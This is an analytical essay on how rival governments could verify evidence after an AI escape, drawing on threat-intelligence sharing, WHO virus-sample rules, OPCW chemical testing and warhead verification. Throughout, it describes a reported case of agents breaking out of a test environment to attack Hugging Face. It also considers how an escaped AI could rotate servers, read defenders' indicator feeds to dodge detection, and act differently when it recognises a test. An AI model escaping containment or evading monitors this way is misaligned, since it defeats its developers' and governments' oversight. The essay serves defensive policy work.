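Attribution is the least certain layer. Companies hit by ransomware have to work out who attacked them before they pay, in case the attacker is under sanctions. They usually match indicators to known groups, but van der Horst, Kho and colleagues point out in *High Stakes, Low Certainty* that ransomware gangs rent their tools to others and change their names. AI models pose a similar difficulty because thousands of customers may use the same one.

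### How defenders pass records on

Most structured sharing uses a format called STIX (Structured Threat Information eXpression). A STIX record is a set of labelled fields that software can read, such as the type of indicator, its value, the time and sometimes a detection rule. A companion protocol, TAXII, moves the records between computers over an encrypted web connection. Recipients can fetch records from a store or subscribe to a stream of new ones.

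Vasan, Benkraouda and colleagues (2026), in *A SoK for SoCs*, describe a typical attack in which an employee opens a PDF that downloads malware, which then gets into a database and sends out gigabytes of data. With some invented details, the company's records might change as follows before it shares them:

| What the company recorded | What it shares |
|---|---|
| A named payroll clerk opened a PDF at 09:14 | The PDF's hash |
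| The computer FINANCE-07 contacted 203.0.113.7 | The address 203.0.113.7, marked as the attacker's |
| The malware used the Log4Shell flaw to enter the customer database | The flaw's public number, CVE-2021-44228 |
| Six gigabytes of customer files left the network | A note that the malware sends out large amounts of data through an unusual port |
| A detection tool that the company built itself raised the alarm | Nothing |

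The shared version still reveals something about the company, because the flaw's number suggests that it was running unpatched software. *Challenges and Opportunities of Blockchain for Cyber Threat Intelligence Sharing* (2022) warns that such records can expose which hardware, software or services an organisation uses.

Vasan and colleagues surveyed 18 practitioners at five organisations, and 17 of them named the exposure of sensitive information as a challenge. Most of the work is still manual. Three recent AI models, told to put privacy first, found nearly all the victims' identities that the researchers had planted in incident reports. But the models had trouble telling the attacker's computers from the victim's. That would be a serious weakness after an AI escape, because the agent starts out on its developer's machines. The name of one of those machines could be both a useful indicator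 and a secret, like the OpenAI server name that helped connect the two investigations in the Hugging Face case.

The sender can also limit who sees a record next. The Traffic Light Protocol, which an international association of incident response teams called FIRST maintains, has five labels:

- **TLP:RED** is for the individual recipients only.
- **TLP:AMBER+STRICT** allows sharing within the recipient's organisation, with people who need to know.
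- **TLP:AMBER** also allows sharing with the organisation's clients.
- **TLP:GREEN** allows sharing within the recipient's wider community, but not in public.
- **TLP:CLEAR** sets no limit.

The labels work only if recipients respect them. If Washington sent Beijing a list marked RED, the officials who received it couldn't pass it to the Chinese cloud companies that would have to run the search. AMBER might allow that, but the two governments would need to agree on whether those companies count as clients.

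Some sharing software has similar settings. *Decaying Indicators of Compromise* (2018) describes the ones in MISP, an open-source platform that NATO uses. A sender can keep a record inside its own organisation, release it to one community or a chosen list, or let it spread to every connected community.

Many industries also have an information sharing and analysis centre, or ISAC, whose members exchange signs of attacks they have seen. Members can share information quickly when they trust each other. The head of threat intelligence at an oil and gas company told researchers that the company quite often received information from its sector's network before its paid suppliers sent the same information.

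### How well sharing works

For *A different cup of TI?* (2020), Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues got rare access to the feeds of two leading commercial suppliers, which together contained about 420,000 indicators from 2013 to 2018. For 22 groups of attackers that both suppliers tracked, on average only 2.5% to 4.0% of the indicators appeared in both feeds, depending on the type. When both suppliers listed an indicator, the slower one listed it more than a month later on average, although that figure comes from only a few dozen cases.

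So little overlap suggests that each supplier misses most of what the attackers do, so an additional source can be very useful. *A Case-Control Measurement Study of OSINT Source Effectiveness for Critical Infrastructure Defense* (2026) found that public research by large security companies added 29.6 percentage points of coverage to the other free sources it tested. In a dispute between states, a victim's list and a developer's list would probably also differ greatly even if both sides were honest, so Beijing shouldn't treat a poor match as evidence of a lie.

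Some types of indicator are shared faster than others. Jin, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Sharing cyber threat intelligence*, collected about six million STIX objects from ten public sources. About 72% of the malicious web addresses appeared in these sources at least as early as on VirusTotal, a widely used service for checking suspicious files and links, but malware signatures appeared much more slowly. They found that 19% of the entries about the attackers' identity contained incorrect information, and that only 0.09% of indicators came with a rule that software could use to detect the attack.

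Many organisations receive more threat information than they share. Galloway, Chang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Actively Understanding the Dynamics and Risks of the Threat Intelligence Ecosystem* by sending harmless but suspicious-looking programs to 30 security vendors. Each program contacted a unique web address when it ran, so the researchers could follow it from one company to the next. Of the vendors, 67% analysed the programs but only 17% shared what they extracted, often hours or days later.

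About 75% of organisations on a MISP platform in Luxembourg shared nothing with the wider community, according to *Efficient Collective Action for Tackling Time-Critical Cybersecurity Threats* (2022). Some may have shared privately, which the data could not show. But organisations have a reason to free-ride, since sharing information is risky and brings the sender little direct benefit, while receiving it carries almost no risk.

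A shared emergency can change those incentives. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, volunteers formed a large community to share attack indicators. *Helping hands* (Bouwman and Le Pochat) measured how much of the community's information was new. Existing abuse-detection systems had already identified 58.4% of the domains on its overall blocklist, but only 25.1% of those related to COVID-19. An escaped AI might similarly motivate defenders who don't normally share, although these volunteers were not rival governments.

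### The 2015 Act and sharing among AI developers

In the United States, much of this exchange depends on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which gives companies legal protection when they share threat data with the government or with each other. The Act's original ten-year term ended in 2025, and Congress has since let it lapse twice (Bureaucracy Times, *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice*, 2026). The latest extension came in a stopgap funding bill in September 2026 (DiMolfetta, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, 2026). As of 5 December, the Act is due to expire on 11 December.

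*Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026) reported that the House version of the annual defence bill would extend the Act for ten years but the Senate version would not. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the relevant Senate committee, wants any long-term renewal to include a free speech provision. In November, 35 business groups argued that renewal had become more urgent because AI can find and exploit software flaws so quickly.

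Even a long renewal of the Act would do little to protect a company that warned Beijing directly, because the Act's protection doesn't cover sharing with foreign powers. An American developer would therefore probably want its own government to send the indicators.

AI developers have begun to set up their own arrangements. In March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum announced that all its member companies had signed an agreement to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying capabilities in advanced AI. Its six members at the time were all American and did not include Hugging Face. That July, the White House's AI Action Plan called for an ISAC for AI, led by the Department of Homeland Security. The agreement and the ISAC would mainly help American companies warn each other.

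### Sharing and accusing between rivals

Rivals have occasionally agreed to exchange indicators. In June 2013, the United States and Russia announced that their computer emergency teams would send each other technical information about malware that seemed to come from the other's territory. Washington would need something close to this in the hypothetical case. But the two governments' wider cooperation on cybersecurity collapsed the next year, after Russia annexed Crimea.

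Public accusations are far more common, and they show how outsiders react when a government withholds its best evidence. In November 2014, hackers crippled the computers of Sony Pictures, which was about to release a comedy about killing North Korea's leader. On 19 December, the FBI blamed the North Korean government. It cited overlapping network addresses and similarities to earlier North Korean malware, but said it could not share everything because it needed to protect its sources and methods.

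Several independent experts, including Schneier, were unconvinced that North Korea had attacked Sony. Attackers can copy each other's code and route their traffic through other people's computers. Some experts suspected a former Sony employee. North Korea denied responsibility and proposed a joint investigation, which the United States rejected.

In January 2015, the FBI's director added that the hackers had sometimes forgotten to disguise their location and had connected from addresses that only North Korea used. Later that month, *The New York Times* reported that the National Security Agency had broken into North Korean networks years earlier. If the report was right, officials had good reason to be confident, but explaining why would have risked exposing that access.

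Most of the doubt faded as outsiders got evidence they could examine. In 2016, a group of security companies led by Novetta compared malware samples and linked the Sony attack to a long series of others. In 2018, US prosecutors published a criminal complaint of more than 170 pages that traced the email and social media accounts behind the attack to a North Korean programmer. North Korea replied that the man did not exist. The complaint came almost four years after the attack, which would be far too slow in an emergency.

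China has used published indicators in its defence. In May 2023, Microsoft and the cyber agencies of the United States and four allies described a Chinese state-backed group called Volt Typhoon that was breaking into American infrastructure. The group mostly used tools already on its victims' computers, so the agencies' advisory relied heavily on descriptions of behaviour. China's foreign ministry called the advisory disinformation. A year later, a Chinese government computer-virus centre claimed that Volt Typhoon was a criminal ransomware gang, partly because of network addresses it said the two shared.

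The agreement of five allied governments may have impressed other countries, but Beijing treated them as a single accuser. It may have responded differently in private. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2025 that Chinese officials made indirect remarks at a closed meeting in Geneva that the American delegation understood as an admission. A rival's public denial therefore doesn't reliably show whether the evidence persuaded it.

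The argument over distillation in September 2026 followed the same pattern of accusation and denial. Third parties had little way to judge it because the most direct evidence was in American companies' customer logs. Cooperation continued despite the dispute. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, reported that Bessent announced the proposed AI incident line only 12 days after the accusation.

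### What indicators could do against a runaway AI

Suppose Washington sends Beijing the hash of the escaped model's weights, the addresses of the copies in Germany and Brazil, and the names of the accounts the model used to rent servers. Chinese technicians search their own logs and find that two of those accounts rented machines in Shanghai. They can now cut off those machines, and they know from their own records that part of the American warning was true.

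They have learned almost nothing about who, if anyone, directs the agent. The same accounts would probably have appeared in the same logs if an American intelligence service had sent it, so the likelihood ratio of a match on that question is close to 1.

Beijing would also have to consider whether the list was a trap. If Washington slipped in the addresses of a Chinese payment service, a company that blocked everything on the list would damage its own country's economy. Chinese technicians could guard against this by checking what normally runs at each address and watching the traffic before blocking it, but this would take time.

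### If the AI keeps changing its traces

An escaped AI could move to new servers faster than governments exchange lists. If it abandoned half of its current addresses every six hours, only about 6% of the addresses on the original list would still be in use after a day.

Human attackers already cause this problem. *Can IOCs Impose Cost?* (Bouwman, Ethembabaoglu and colleagues, 2025) compared two commercial feeds with a year of traffic records from government networks. About 248,000 indicators appeared in the traffic within 50 days of their publication. For 81% of them, all the activity came before publication, so the attackers had apparently stopped using them by then. The researchers couldn't check whether each match was a real attack, and networks outside government might show a different pattern.

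An AI agent may be even harder to track. Hugging Face described its intruder as a swarm that worked from many short-lived test environments, with a control system that moved itself between public services. Blocking those services would also cut off their legitimate users.

The first list is also likely to be incomplete. *Investigating the Temporal Dynamics of Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Kodituwakku, Xu and colleagues, 2024) tracked indicators for six serious software flaws across 16 suppliers. For a flaw in the file-transfer program MOVEit, the first indicators came out 30 days after its disclosure and made up 44% of the eventual total. Five days later, 98% were available. A government that checked the first list, found nothing and stopped looking would have missed most of the indicators.

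This objection is strong against a single list but weaker against a continuous feed, which TAXII already supports. A developer that still receives its agent's logs could add new addresses within minutes. But once a copy runs entirely on somebody else's computers, the developer may see no more of its activity than anyone else does.

Old indicators remain useful for checking a claim. If Chinese technicians kept last week's logs, they can search them for an address that the AI has since abandoned. Descriptions of the AI's behaviour should stay useful for longer than addresses. A large model needs a lot of computing hardware wherever it runs, so a new account that rents many powerful chips would be worth investigating, though it would not be proof, because many ordinary companies do the same.

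### If indicators reveal what the sender can detect

Anyone who reads a list of indicators can see which traces the sender has found and infer which it may have missed. Commercial suppliers usually vet their customers so that attackers can't easily find out that someone has noticed them.

The escaped AI might also read the list. If it has broken into a Chinese company that receives the list, it could abandon the listed servers and keep using the others. In a 2025 study, Bouwman and colleagues found that, after adjusting for other differences, the chance of seeing a given indicator in traffic on any day fell by 3.2 percentage points after publication. The drop is small, and they warn that publication may not have caused it. But an AI that reads every feed it can reach might react faster than a human team. Sending the list only to a few named people, under a label that limits further sharing,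 would reduce the risk.

Beijing would also read the list for clues about American spying. Indicators from the developer's own logs, or from victims who agreed to share them, would reveal little. The addresses of copies in China are riskier to share if they come only from an American intelligence source. Even if the two sides compared their lists privately, the comparison would reveal any addresses that appeared on both. Washington could instead describe how the copies behave and let Chinese technicians find the servers themselves. That would take longer, but it wouldn't reveal that American officials already had the addresses.

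## Sharing samples, as health and chemical-weapons agencies do

Indicators would help Beijing find the escaped AI, but Chinese officials would still have only Washington's word for what kind of AI it is and how it behaves. When health agencies and chemical-weapons inspectors have similar doubts, they try to get a sample they can test themselves.

Suppose a government reports a new flu virus that resists the usual drug. A foreign laboratory that receives only the report has to trust the people who wrote it. If it also receives a vial of the virus, its staff can test the drug on the virus themselves. Writing a false report is easy, but making a virus that passes this test would be very hard. The laboratory would still need records to know where the virus came from and how many people have caught it.

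A company can also use the same vial to develop and patent a vaccine, then sell it at a price that the country that sent the vial may not be able to afford. In 2006 a dispute over this led one of the countries worst affected by bird flu to stop sharing samples.

### Indonesia's refusal to share bird flu viruses

For decades, countries have sent flu viruses to a network of laboratories that the World Health Organization (WHO) coordinates. National centres collect viruses from patients and send some to a few specialised laboratories, which track how flu is changing and prepare strains for vaccine makers. By 2016 the network had 152 laboratories, including 143 national centres in 113 countries, according to WHO's *Review of the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework* (2017). The network ran largely on trust, since no treaty had set it up and so none obliged its members to share, as Fidler's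 *Influenza Virus Samples, International Law, and Global Health Diplomacy* (2008) points out.

In late 2006, Indonesia stopped sending WHO its samples of H5N1, a bird flu virus that many experts feared could cause a pandemic. It was reportedly reacting to news that an Australian company had developed a vaccine from a strain Indonesia had supplied. WHO also acknowledged attempts to patent modified versions of shared H5N1 viruses without the consent of the countries that sent them.

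Indonesia considered the system unfair. Developing countries gave their viruses away, and companies in rich countries used them to make patented products that the developing countries couldn't afford. In a pandemic, those countries might get no vaccine at all. Indonesia therefore wanted better access to vaccines before it would share viruses again. *Towards mutual trust, transparency and equity in virus sharing mechanism* (2008) sets out the Indonesian position and bases it on each country's sovereignty over its biological materials, transparency, and fairness between rich and poor countries.

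WHO and the United States thought Indonesia was endangering everyone. Without its virus samples, scientists couldn't follow how H5N1 was changing or keep tests and vaccines up to date. The US delegation to WHO's annual assembly in 2007 insisted that all countries had to share samples "without preconditions" under the International Health Regulations, a revised treaty on disease outbreaks that was about to take effect. WHO's director-general, Margaret Chan, also argued that a country that withheld bird flu viruses would fail to meet the regulations.

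The regulations were less clear than that. They require states to send WHO "public health information", and lawyers disagreed about whether this includes virus samples. Fidler describes one reading in which it must, because disease surveillance can't work without samples, and another in which "information" has its ordinary meaning of facts and knowledge, which excludes them. Indonesia also borrowed arguments from the Convention on Biological Diversity, which gives states control over genetic resources in their territory. Fidler considers the convention a poor fit because it protects things a country wants to conserve, whereas bird flu had spread into Indonesia from outside and everyone wanted to get rid of it.

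An agreement between Washington and Beijing to exchange "information" about AI incidents would have the same ambiguity. After an escape, Chinese officials might argue that the word covers access to the model, and American officials would say it doesn't.

In March 2007, the United States and Japan offered $18 million to help six developing countries, including Indonesia, make and stockpile vaccines, but the stand-off continued. In May, after last-minute negotiations, WHO's members adopted a resolution that called for timely sharing of viruses and fair sharing of the benefits, but left most of the details for later.

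### The 2011 influenza framework

Working out the details took four more years. In 2011, WHO's 194 member states set up the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework, which puts virus sharing and benefit sharing "on an equal footing". It covers flu viruses that could cause a human pandemic but not seasonal flu.

The framework uses two standard contracts. One governs transfers between laboratories inside WHO's network. The other is for anyone outside it who receives a virus, such as a vaccine company or a university, and it ties access to benefits. Under the 2011 text of this second contract, WHO requires a maker of vaccines or antiviral drugs to accept at least two of these six commitments:

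- donate at least 10% of its pandemic vaccine to WHO as it comes off the production line
- reserve at least 10% of that vaccine for WHO at affordable prices
- donate an agreed number of antiviral treatments
- reserve an agreed number of antiviral treatments at affordable prices
- license its technology to manufacturers in developing countries on fair terms
- grant licences free of royalties to those manufacturers or to WHO

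The vaccine percentages are negotiable between 5% and 20%. Other recipients have lighter duties. A recipient may normally pass the virus on only to someone who has also signed a contract with WHO, and a notice in the package reminds the recipient to sign one. A public online system records each shipment. Disputes that can't be settled by negotiation go to binding arbitration.

WHO's *Standard Material Transfer Agreements (SMTA2) and other contracts* lists agreements with 15 makers of vaccines and antivirals, which together promise about four times as much pandemic vaccine as WHO had during the 2009 swine flu pandemic. Another 76 agreements are with universities and research institutes. These institutions don't have to offer anything in return for samples, but 29 did, mostly training for laboratory staff.

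WHO can hold companies to these promises only after a pandemic begins, so the most important part of the framework remains untested. But the companies signed before the emergency, when they had time to negotiate and nobody knew who would need the vaccine first. Washington and Beijing could similarly agree in advance on what a laboratory may do with the AI evidence it receives.

### Did countries share more?

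The evidence is mixed, and none of it compares the framework with what would have happened without it. An official review in 2016 found that the framework was "being well implemented", according to WHO's *Background to decision WHA70(10)8(b)*. But it also warned that the framework would remain relevant only if countries kept sharing viruses.

In August 2018, *China Has Been Withholding Bird Flu Samples for a Year* (Fleishman, 2018) relayed a *New York Times* report that the Chinese government had withheld samples of H7N9 from American researchers for more than a year. This strain of bird flu had killed about 40% of the people known to have caught it. The health law scholars Thomas Bollyky and David Fidler argued at the time that the decline in sharing was "not just about China". According to KFF's *International Community Should Strengthen Global Mechanism For Virus Sample Sharing*, they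 thought the framework hadn't failed, but that it "facilitates, but does not mandate" sharing.

The H7N9 case is a worrying precedent for exchanging AI samples, because it involved the same two rivals and a virus that neither had made. If China would withhold a natural virus that threatened its own people, the United States is unlikely to hand over a model that cost an American company a fortune to build.

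More recently, New England Public Media (2025) reported that fewer flu viruses were reaching the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, according to two former officials of the agency. They blamed the US withdrawal from WHO, which they said had made other countries unsure that Americans would share data in return. WHO had also seen fewer samples going to the other big laboratories, so distrust of the United States may not fully explain the drop. The drop is also not a direct test of the framework, since most flu samples are of seasonal flu.

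The framework also has a gap that matters greatly for AI. A virus's genetic sequence is a string of letters that a scientist can email. A laboratory with modern equipment can use it to build the virus, or a harmless relative for a vaccine, without receiving a physical sample. In 2013, Chinese scientists immediately released the H7N9 sequences from the first human cases. Others used them to make and test candidate vaccine viruses within a few weeks, according to *GISAID*, an article on the database that carried the sequences.

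Sequences fall outside the framework's definition of biological materials, so a company can download one without signing the contract. IP-Watch's *WHO Flu Pandemic Framework Working, Group Says; Others Concerned* (2016) reported that a WHO representative conceded that access to sequence data "does not trigger anything" under the framework. The contract works only while the company needs something the network controls.

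A genetic sequence can't fully replace a sample of the virus. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the virologist Scott Weaver called for better rules on "sharing the materials themselves, not just the genetic sequences", according to Axios' *Coronavirus pandemic exposes legal gaps for sharing virus samples* (2020). His centre in Texas had supplied virus samples, RNA or clones to 90 institutions, but China had not given it a sample or asked for one.

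### The Pandemic Agreement and its missing annex

After COVID-19, governments tried to extend the same bargain to other dangerous pathogens. WHO's members adopted a legally binding Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025 but left out the hardest part, an annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing. Countries cannot sign the agreement until the annex is complete, which *Governing Pandemics Snapshot* (2026) describes as unusual in international law.

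They missed their first deadline. On 22 May 2026, the World Health Assembly gave the negotiators another year, until May 2027. Buder (2026), in *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*, describes the two models that they have considered since July, one from the Africa Group and one from the European Union. Both include a network of laboratories that WHO would coordinate, binding contracts, and a permanent identifier that links each sample to any sequence scientists derive from it. They differ mainly in who keeps control:

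| | African "federated" model | EU "hybrid" model |
|---|---|---|
| Where sequence data stay | With the country or region that supplied them | In existing databases, some open to anyone |
| What users get | The results of an analysis, after registering | Often the data themselves |
| When duties begin | Manufacturers sign before they get access | Depends on the type of user and whether there is an emergency |
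| Main objection | It could slow research | Companies could avoid sharing benefits |

Under the African model, a manufacturer would have to donate 10% of any resulting product and supply another 10% at cost, according to *Pandemic Talks* (Cullinan, 2026). To study a sequence, a scientist would send the analysis to the country that holds the data and get back only the answer. The proposal addresses the complaint about speed by citing a European genetic data project that works this way across 22 countries and can reportedly respond in 5 to 30 minutes.

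Knowledge Ecology International, an advocacy group, objects to tying benefits to access at all, because companies can often get a pathogen or its sequence elsewhere and would then have little reason to sign an agreement with WHO. The group would require any company that wants to sell pandemic products to have such an agreement, wherever it got the pathogen.

Governments haven't agreed on whether sharing should be a legal duty. In September, many countries, mostly developed ones, wanted states to notify WHO within 24 hours of identifying a dangerous pathogen, according to *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), an account from the advocacy group Third World Network. Other countries wanted to assess the risk first, since a scientist might find a new virus in remote wildlife that poses no immediate threat to people. A delegate from a developing country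 said that countries like theirs could not accept a duty to share while rich countries resisted sharing benefits early in an outbreak.

When the ninth round opened on 2 November, Pakistan's representative explained why tracing matters to the countries that supply pathogens: "Countries will share rapidly and confidently when they can see what comes back." *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that Indonesia, nearly twenty years after its own refusal, spoke for a group of countries that want stronger guarantees. China is also in that group.

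News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026) reports that the round ended on 13 November with considerable progress on access and benefits but no agreement. Negotiators plan to meet again in January, February and March. Even if they succeed, the rules will have taken far longer to write than governments would have during an AI escape. Two governments that wanted to exchange AI samples in an emergency would therefore need to settle the terms beforehand.

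### How chemical-weapons inspectors handle a disputed sample

Influenza laboratories mostly trust each other's results and argue about who profits. In chemical-weapons cases, the argument is usually about the result itself, because it may imply that a government has committed a crime. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which enforces the 1997 treaty banning these weapons, has therefore developed a procedure for samples that someone will dispute:

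1. Inspectors take a sample, or receive part of one that the local authorities took. They seal the container so that anyone can see if it has been opened, and the inspected state may keep a portion.
2. They bring it to the OPCW's own laboratory in the Netherlands and record everyone who handles it on the way.
3. Staff there check the seals and split the sample. They also prepare control samples, some clean and some containing a chemical that they have added on purpose.
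4. At least two outside laboratories each receive a set of containers, without knowing which hold the real sample.
5. The laboratories report what they found in each container, and the OPCW compares their answers.

The outside laboratories belong to member states, including Russia and China, and have to pass regular tests to stay on the OPCW's list.

The seals and custody records make it hard to swap the sample after collection, and the retained portion lets the inspected state repeat the test. A clean control would probably expose a laboratory that reports whatever it expects to find. Using several laboratories makes it less likely that one careless or dishonest team decides the result. But the procedure can't rule out that someone planted the chemical before the inspectors arrived.

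### The Salisbury poisoning

On 4 March 2018, Sergei Skripal, a former Russian military intelligence officer who had spied for Britain, collapsed with his daughter Yulia on a bench in the English city of Salisbury. A police officer, Nick Bailey, also fell seriously ill. British government scientists at Porton Down identified the poison as a Novichok, one of a group of nerve agents that the Soviet Union developed.

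On 12 March, Prime Minister Theresa May told Parliament that there were two plausible explanations: the Russian state had attacked Britain, or it had lost control of its nerve agent and let it fall into other hands. A government trying to explain an AI attack might have to choose between the same two explanations. Russia accepted neither and asked for a sample. Britain refused to give one to its main suspect and invited the OPCW instead.

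An OPCW team worked in Britain from 21 to 23 March. It checked the three patients' identities against official photo documents, took their blood, and collected samples from places that might still be contaminated. Britain supplied medical information, its own test results and portions of the samples it had already taken. The team did not have to rely on the British samples because it had also taken its own.

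Four outside laboratories analysed the material. In a summary published on 12 April, the OPCW confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical and added that it was very pure. The chemical's name and structure appeared only in a classified report, which went to all member states, including Russia. Member governments could therefore have their own chemists examine the details, while the public had to trust the OPCW's conclusion. Britain did not need to publish a description of a nerve agent that terrorists might try to copy.

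Russia still rejected the result and argued that other countries could also make Novichok. The OPCW's executive council had already voted down Russia's proposal for a joint investigation with Britain, by 15 to 6 with 17 abstentions. On 14 April, the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said that a Swiss laboratory had found traces of BZ, a different chemical weapon that Western countries had possessed. The OPCW replied that a chemical used to make BZ had been in one of its control samples and had nothing to do with Salisbury.

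So one of the precautions against error became a reason for public doubt. Lavrov's claim was misleading, but ordinary readers couldn't check the OPCW's answer because the laboratory reports were secret. Examiners who used controls in an AI case could publish a hash of the full list of controls before testing, then reveal the list if anyone misrepresented a control as evidence.

It's hard to tell how many governments the laboratory results persuaded. More than 20 countries had expelled Russian diplomats by the end of March, two weeks before the OPCW reported. Most were British allies, and they acted on Britain's own evidence. The results may have mattered more to undecided governments, or made it harder for Russia to deny that a nerve agent had been used.

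### From the poison to the culprit

The laboratories identified the poison but not who had used it. The head of Porton Down said on 3 April that his scientists had not established where the nerve agent came from, and that the government had reached its conclusion using other information as well. Impurities can sometimes reveal how and where someone made a chemical, but this nerve agent had almost none. The OPCW's mission was only to identify the substance. In June 2018, its members voted 82 to 24 to let it investigate who was responsible for chemical attacks.

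The case against Russia relied on other evidence. On 13 April, Britain's national security adviser disclosed intelligence that Russia had tested ways of delivering nerve agents, including on door handles. In September, British prosecutors charged two Russians whose movements police had tracked through security cameras and travel records. Police had also found traces of Novichok in the men's London hotel room. Prime Minister Theresa May identified them as military intelligence officers. Both men denied involvement on Russian television and said they had visited Salisbury to see its cathedral.

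The laboratory work could not have settled which of May's two explanations was right, because the same molecule would have been on the door handle whether a Russian officer had put it there on orders or a criminal had used a stolen supply. An AI sample has the same limitation, since an escaped copy and a copy that an intelligence service sent on a mission could have identical weights.

### What could serve as a sample of an AI

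No state has given a rival a sample of a runaway AI, so the ranking below is a judgement. It compares four things a developer could offer in a dispute like the one between Washington and Beijing.

| Kind of sample | What a tester could learn | Rank by proof | Rank by secrets lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | What the model can do, and whether someone may have planted hidden behaviour | 1 | 1 |
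| Restricted access to a running copy | How the model behaves on tasks the tester chooses | 2 | 2 |
| Captured tools | How the agent broke in, and whether the same agent hit several victims | 3 | 3 |
| Selected outputs | That some model can produce text like this | 4 | 4 |

The two rankings match because a tester with more freedom learns more and can also extract more secrets. The main exception is evidence that Beijing collects for itself.

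**Model weights.** With the full weights, Chinese experts could run as many tests as they liked and look inside the model. They could check whether its behaviour in the break-in was typical, and search for signs that someone had trained it to attack. But they would also have a working copy of the model. Even the weights would be weak evidence about who directed the agent, because its orders would normally be in its instructions.

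**Restricted access to a running copy.** The developer could keep the model on its own computers and let Chinese experts send it tasks. This resembles the African approach to pathogen data, in which the data stay in place and only results leave. The experts might recreate the test from which the agent escaped and see whether new copies try to escape. If copies tried in 5% of runs, the experts would need 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one attempt.

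If the model repeatedly broke out during testing without being told to, an accident would be more plausible. But the experts would need to know that they were testing the right model and that nobody had retrained it to misbehave for the test. A sealed computer might confirm which file is running. The model might also recognise the test and act differently. The developer would want to limit the number and length of the model's answers to guard against distillation.

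**Captured tools** are the programs, scripts and stored files that the agent leaves behind. They are the closest equivalent to the residue on a door handle. Chinese experts could run a captured program on an isolated computer to confirm that it breaks into the victim's system, and compare it with programs from victims in Germany and Brazil. Washington might reveal undisclosed software flaws if it supplied the tools itself. If Chinese technicians recovered them from Chinese servers instead, Washington would reveal nothing that the agent hadn't already left there, and Beijing would have much less reason to suspect a fake.

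Captured files may include the agent's logs, as they did at Hugging Face. Logs are especially useful because they may contain instructions, which weights usually don't, but they are as easy to falsify as any other transcript.

**Selected outputs.** The developer might send a few pages of the agent's reasoning or some of the code it wrote. This would be quick and fairly safe, but the developer chooses what to send and could have produced it with another model. Selected outputs would be more useful as a supplement to other evidence. For example, if the code matched a program Beijing had already found on one of its servers, Chinese experts would know that the two had a common source.

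### Blind tests for AI models

A neutral organisation could adapt the OPCW's controls for cases in which a developer admits that its model was probably the intruder, but nobody has captured the weights. It could arrange for four laboratories to test three models, labelled A, B and C, only one of which is the suspect. Each laboratory would give the models tasks like those in the break-in, compare their behaviour with the traces on the victim's servers, and pick the closest match.

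If the laboratories were only guessing, the chance that all four would pick the suspect would be 1 in 81. This assumes that their errors are independent, which they might not be if all four used the same method. The controls would also have to be similar to the suspect, because matching a very capable intruder to the only very capable model of the three would prove little.

The result would help show which AI carried out the attack. Beijing could also take part without access to the model's weights, since one of the four laboratories could be Chinese. But the laboratories would have to agree on what counts as a match before seeing the results, and AI has no equivalent of the OPCW's long record of testing its laboratories.

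### Where the comparison with viruses and poisons fails

Testing a chemical sample uses it up. A virus can be grown, but that takes equipment, skill and time, and the shipping record at least shows who received a vial. But anyone with access to a weights file can copy it perfectly and keep the copy without leaving a trace that the sender could find. In this respect, weights are more like a genetic sequence than a vial, and the influenza framework failed to cover sequences. A sender can give weights to several laboratories without dividing a limited supply, but each additional laboratory is another place from which someone could steal the model.

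A running copy may also be dangerous in a way that laboratories aren't used to, because unlike a virus, it can look for weaknesses in its containment. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face started out in a test environment meant to contain them. A foreign laboratory that ran an escaped model to find out how it had escaped could cause a second incident, and would know less about the model than the developer that failed to contain it. The safest tests would examine only the model's file, logs and tools without running it, but those tests reveal the least about how it behaves.

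The most serious difference is that a model's weights are a finished product, while a flu virus is only the starting point for a vaccine. A company that receives a virus still needs factories, trials and regulators' approval before it has anything to sell, which gives WHO time to enforce its contract and something valuable to ask for. A government that received a model's weights could promise not to use the model or train other models on its outputs, but it wouldn't need the sender's cooperation afterwards, and the sender couldn't see whether it kept the promise.

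In the invented case, Beijing may not need to ask for a sample. If the copies in China keep their weights on Chinese servers, technicians who seize those servers will probably have the whole model. Washington would then be asking Beijing to switch off the machines and also to destroy a very valuable model that it had obtained without breaking into anyone's computers. Washington could ask that American or neutral observers watch the deletion, but they couldn't know whether someone had copied the disk beforehand.

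## Inspecting secret objects, as arms inspectors do

A laboratory can closely study any sample it receives, so a developer would be reluctant to hand over a model. Nuclear inspectors, who get much less access, need to be confident that an object is a real warhead without learning anything about its design.

Past treaties between the United States and Russia mostly avoided this problem by limiting deployed weapons, which inspectors can check by counting silos, submarines and bombers. A treaty that also covered warheads in storage would require inspectors to check the warheads themselves. Suppose a state promises to dismantle 100 warheads and presents 100 sealed containers. If ten of them hold scrap metal, it has secretly kept ten warheads. But an inspector who looked inside, or took a detailed radiation image, could learn how the warheads work.

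### Checking properties or comparing with a template

Glaser, Barak and Goldston, in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, describe two ways to check a warhead. In the attribute approach, the two sides agree on a few properties that any warhead should have, such as a minimum mass of plutonium, and check only whether the object has them. The United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on this approach from 1996 to 2002. The approach needs no secret reference object, but once the thresholds are fixed, a cheat knows what a fake has to contain, and a plain lump of plutonium just above the minimum mass might pass.

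In the template approach, inspectors compare the object with a warhead they already believe is genuine. This method is harder to cheat because the comparison can cover the object's whole shape and composition. It can also distinguish one type of warhead from another and show that some of the plutonium is missing. But inspectors first need a genuine warhead, and the measurements are highly secret.

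### Information barriers and the double trust problem

The usual way to protect those measurements is an information barrier, a device that measures the secret object and shows inspectors only a yes-or-no result, such as a green or red light. Both sides have to trust the device. The host, which owns the warhead, fears that it will secretly record or transmit the design, while the inspector fears that someone has rigged it to show green whatever is in the container.

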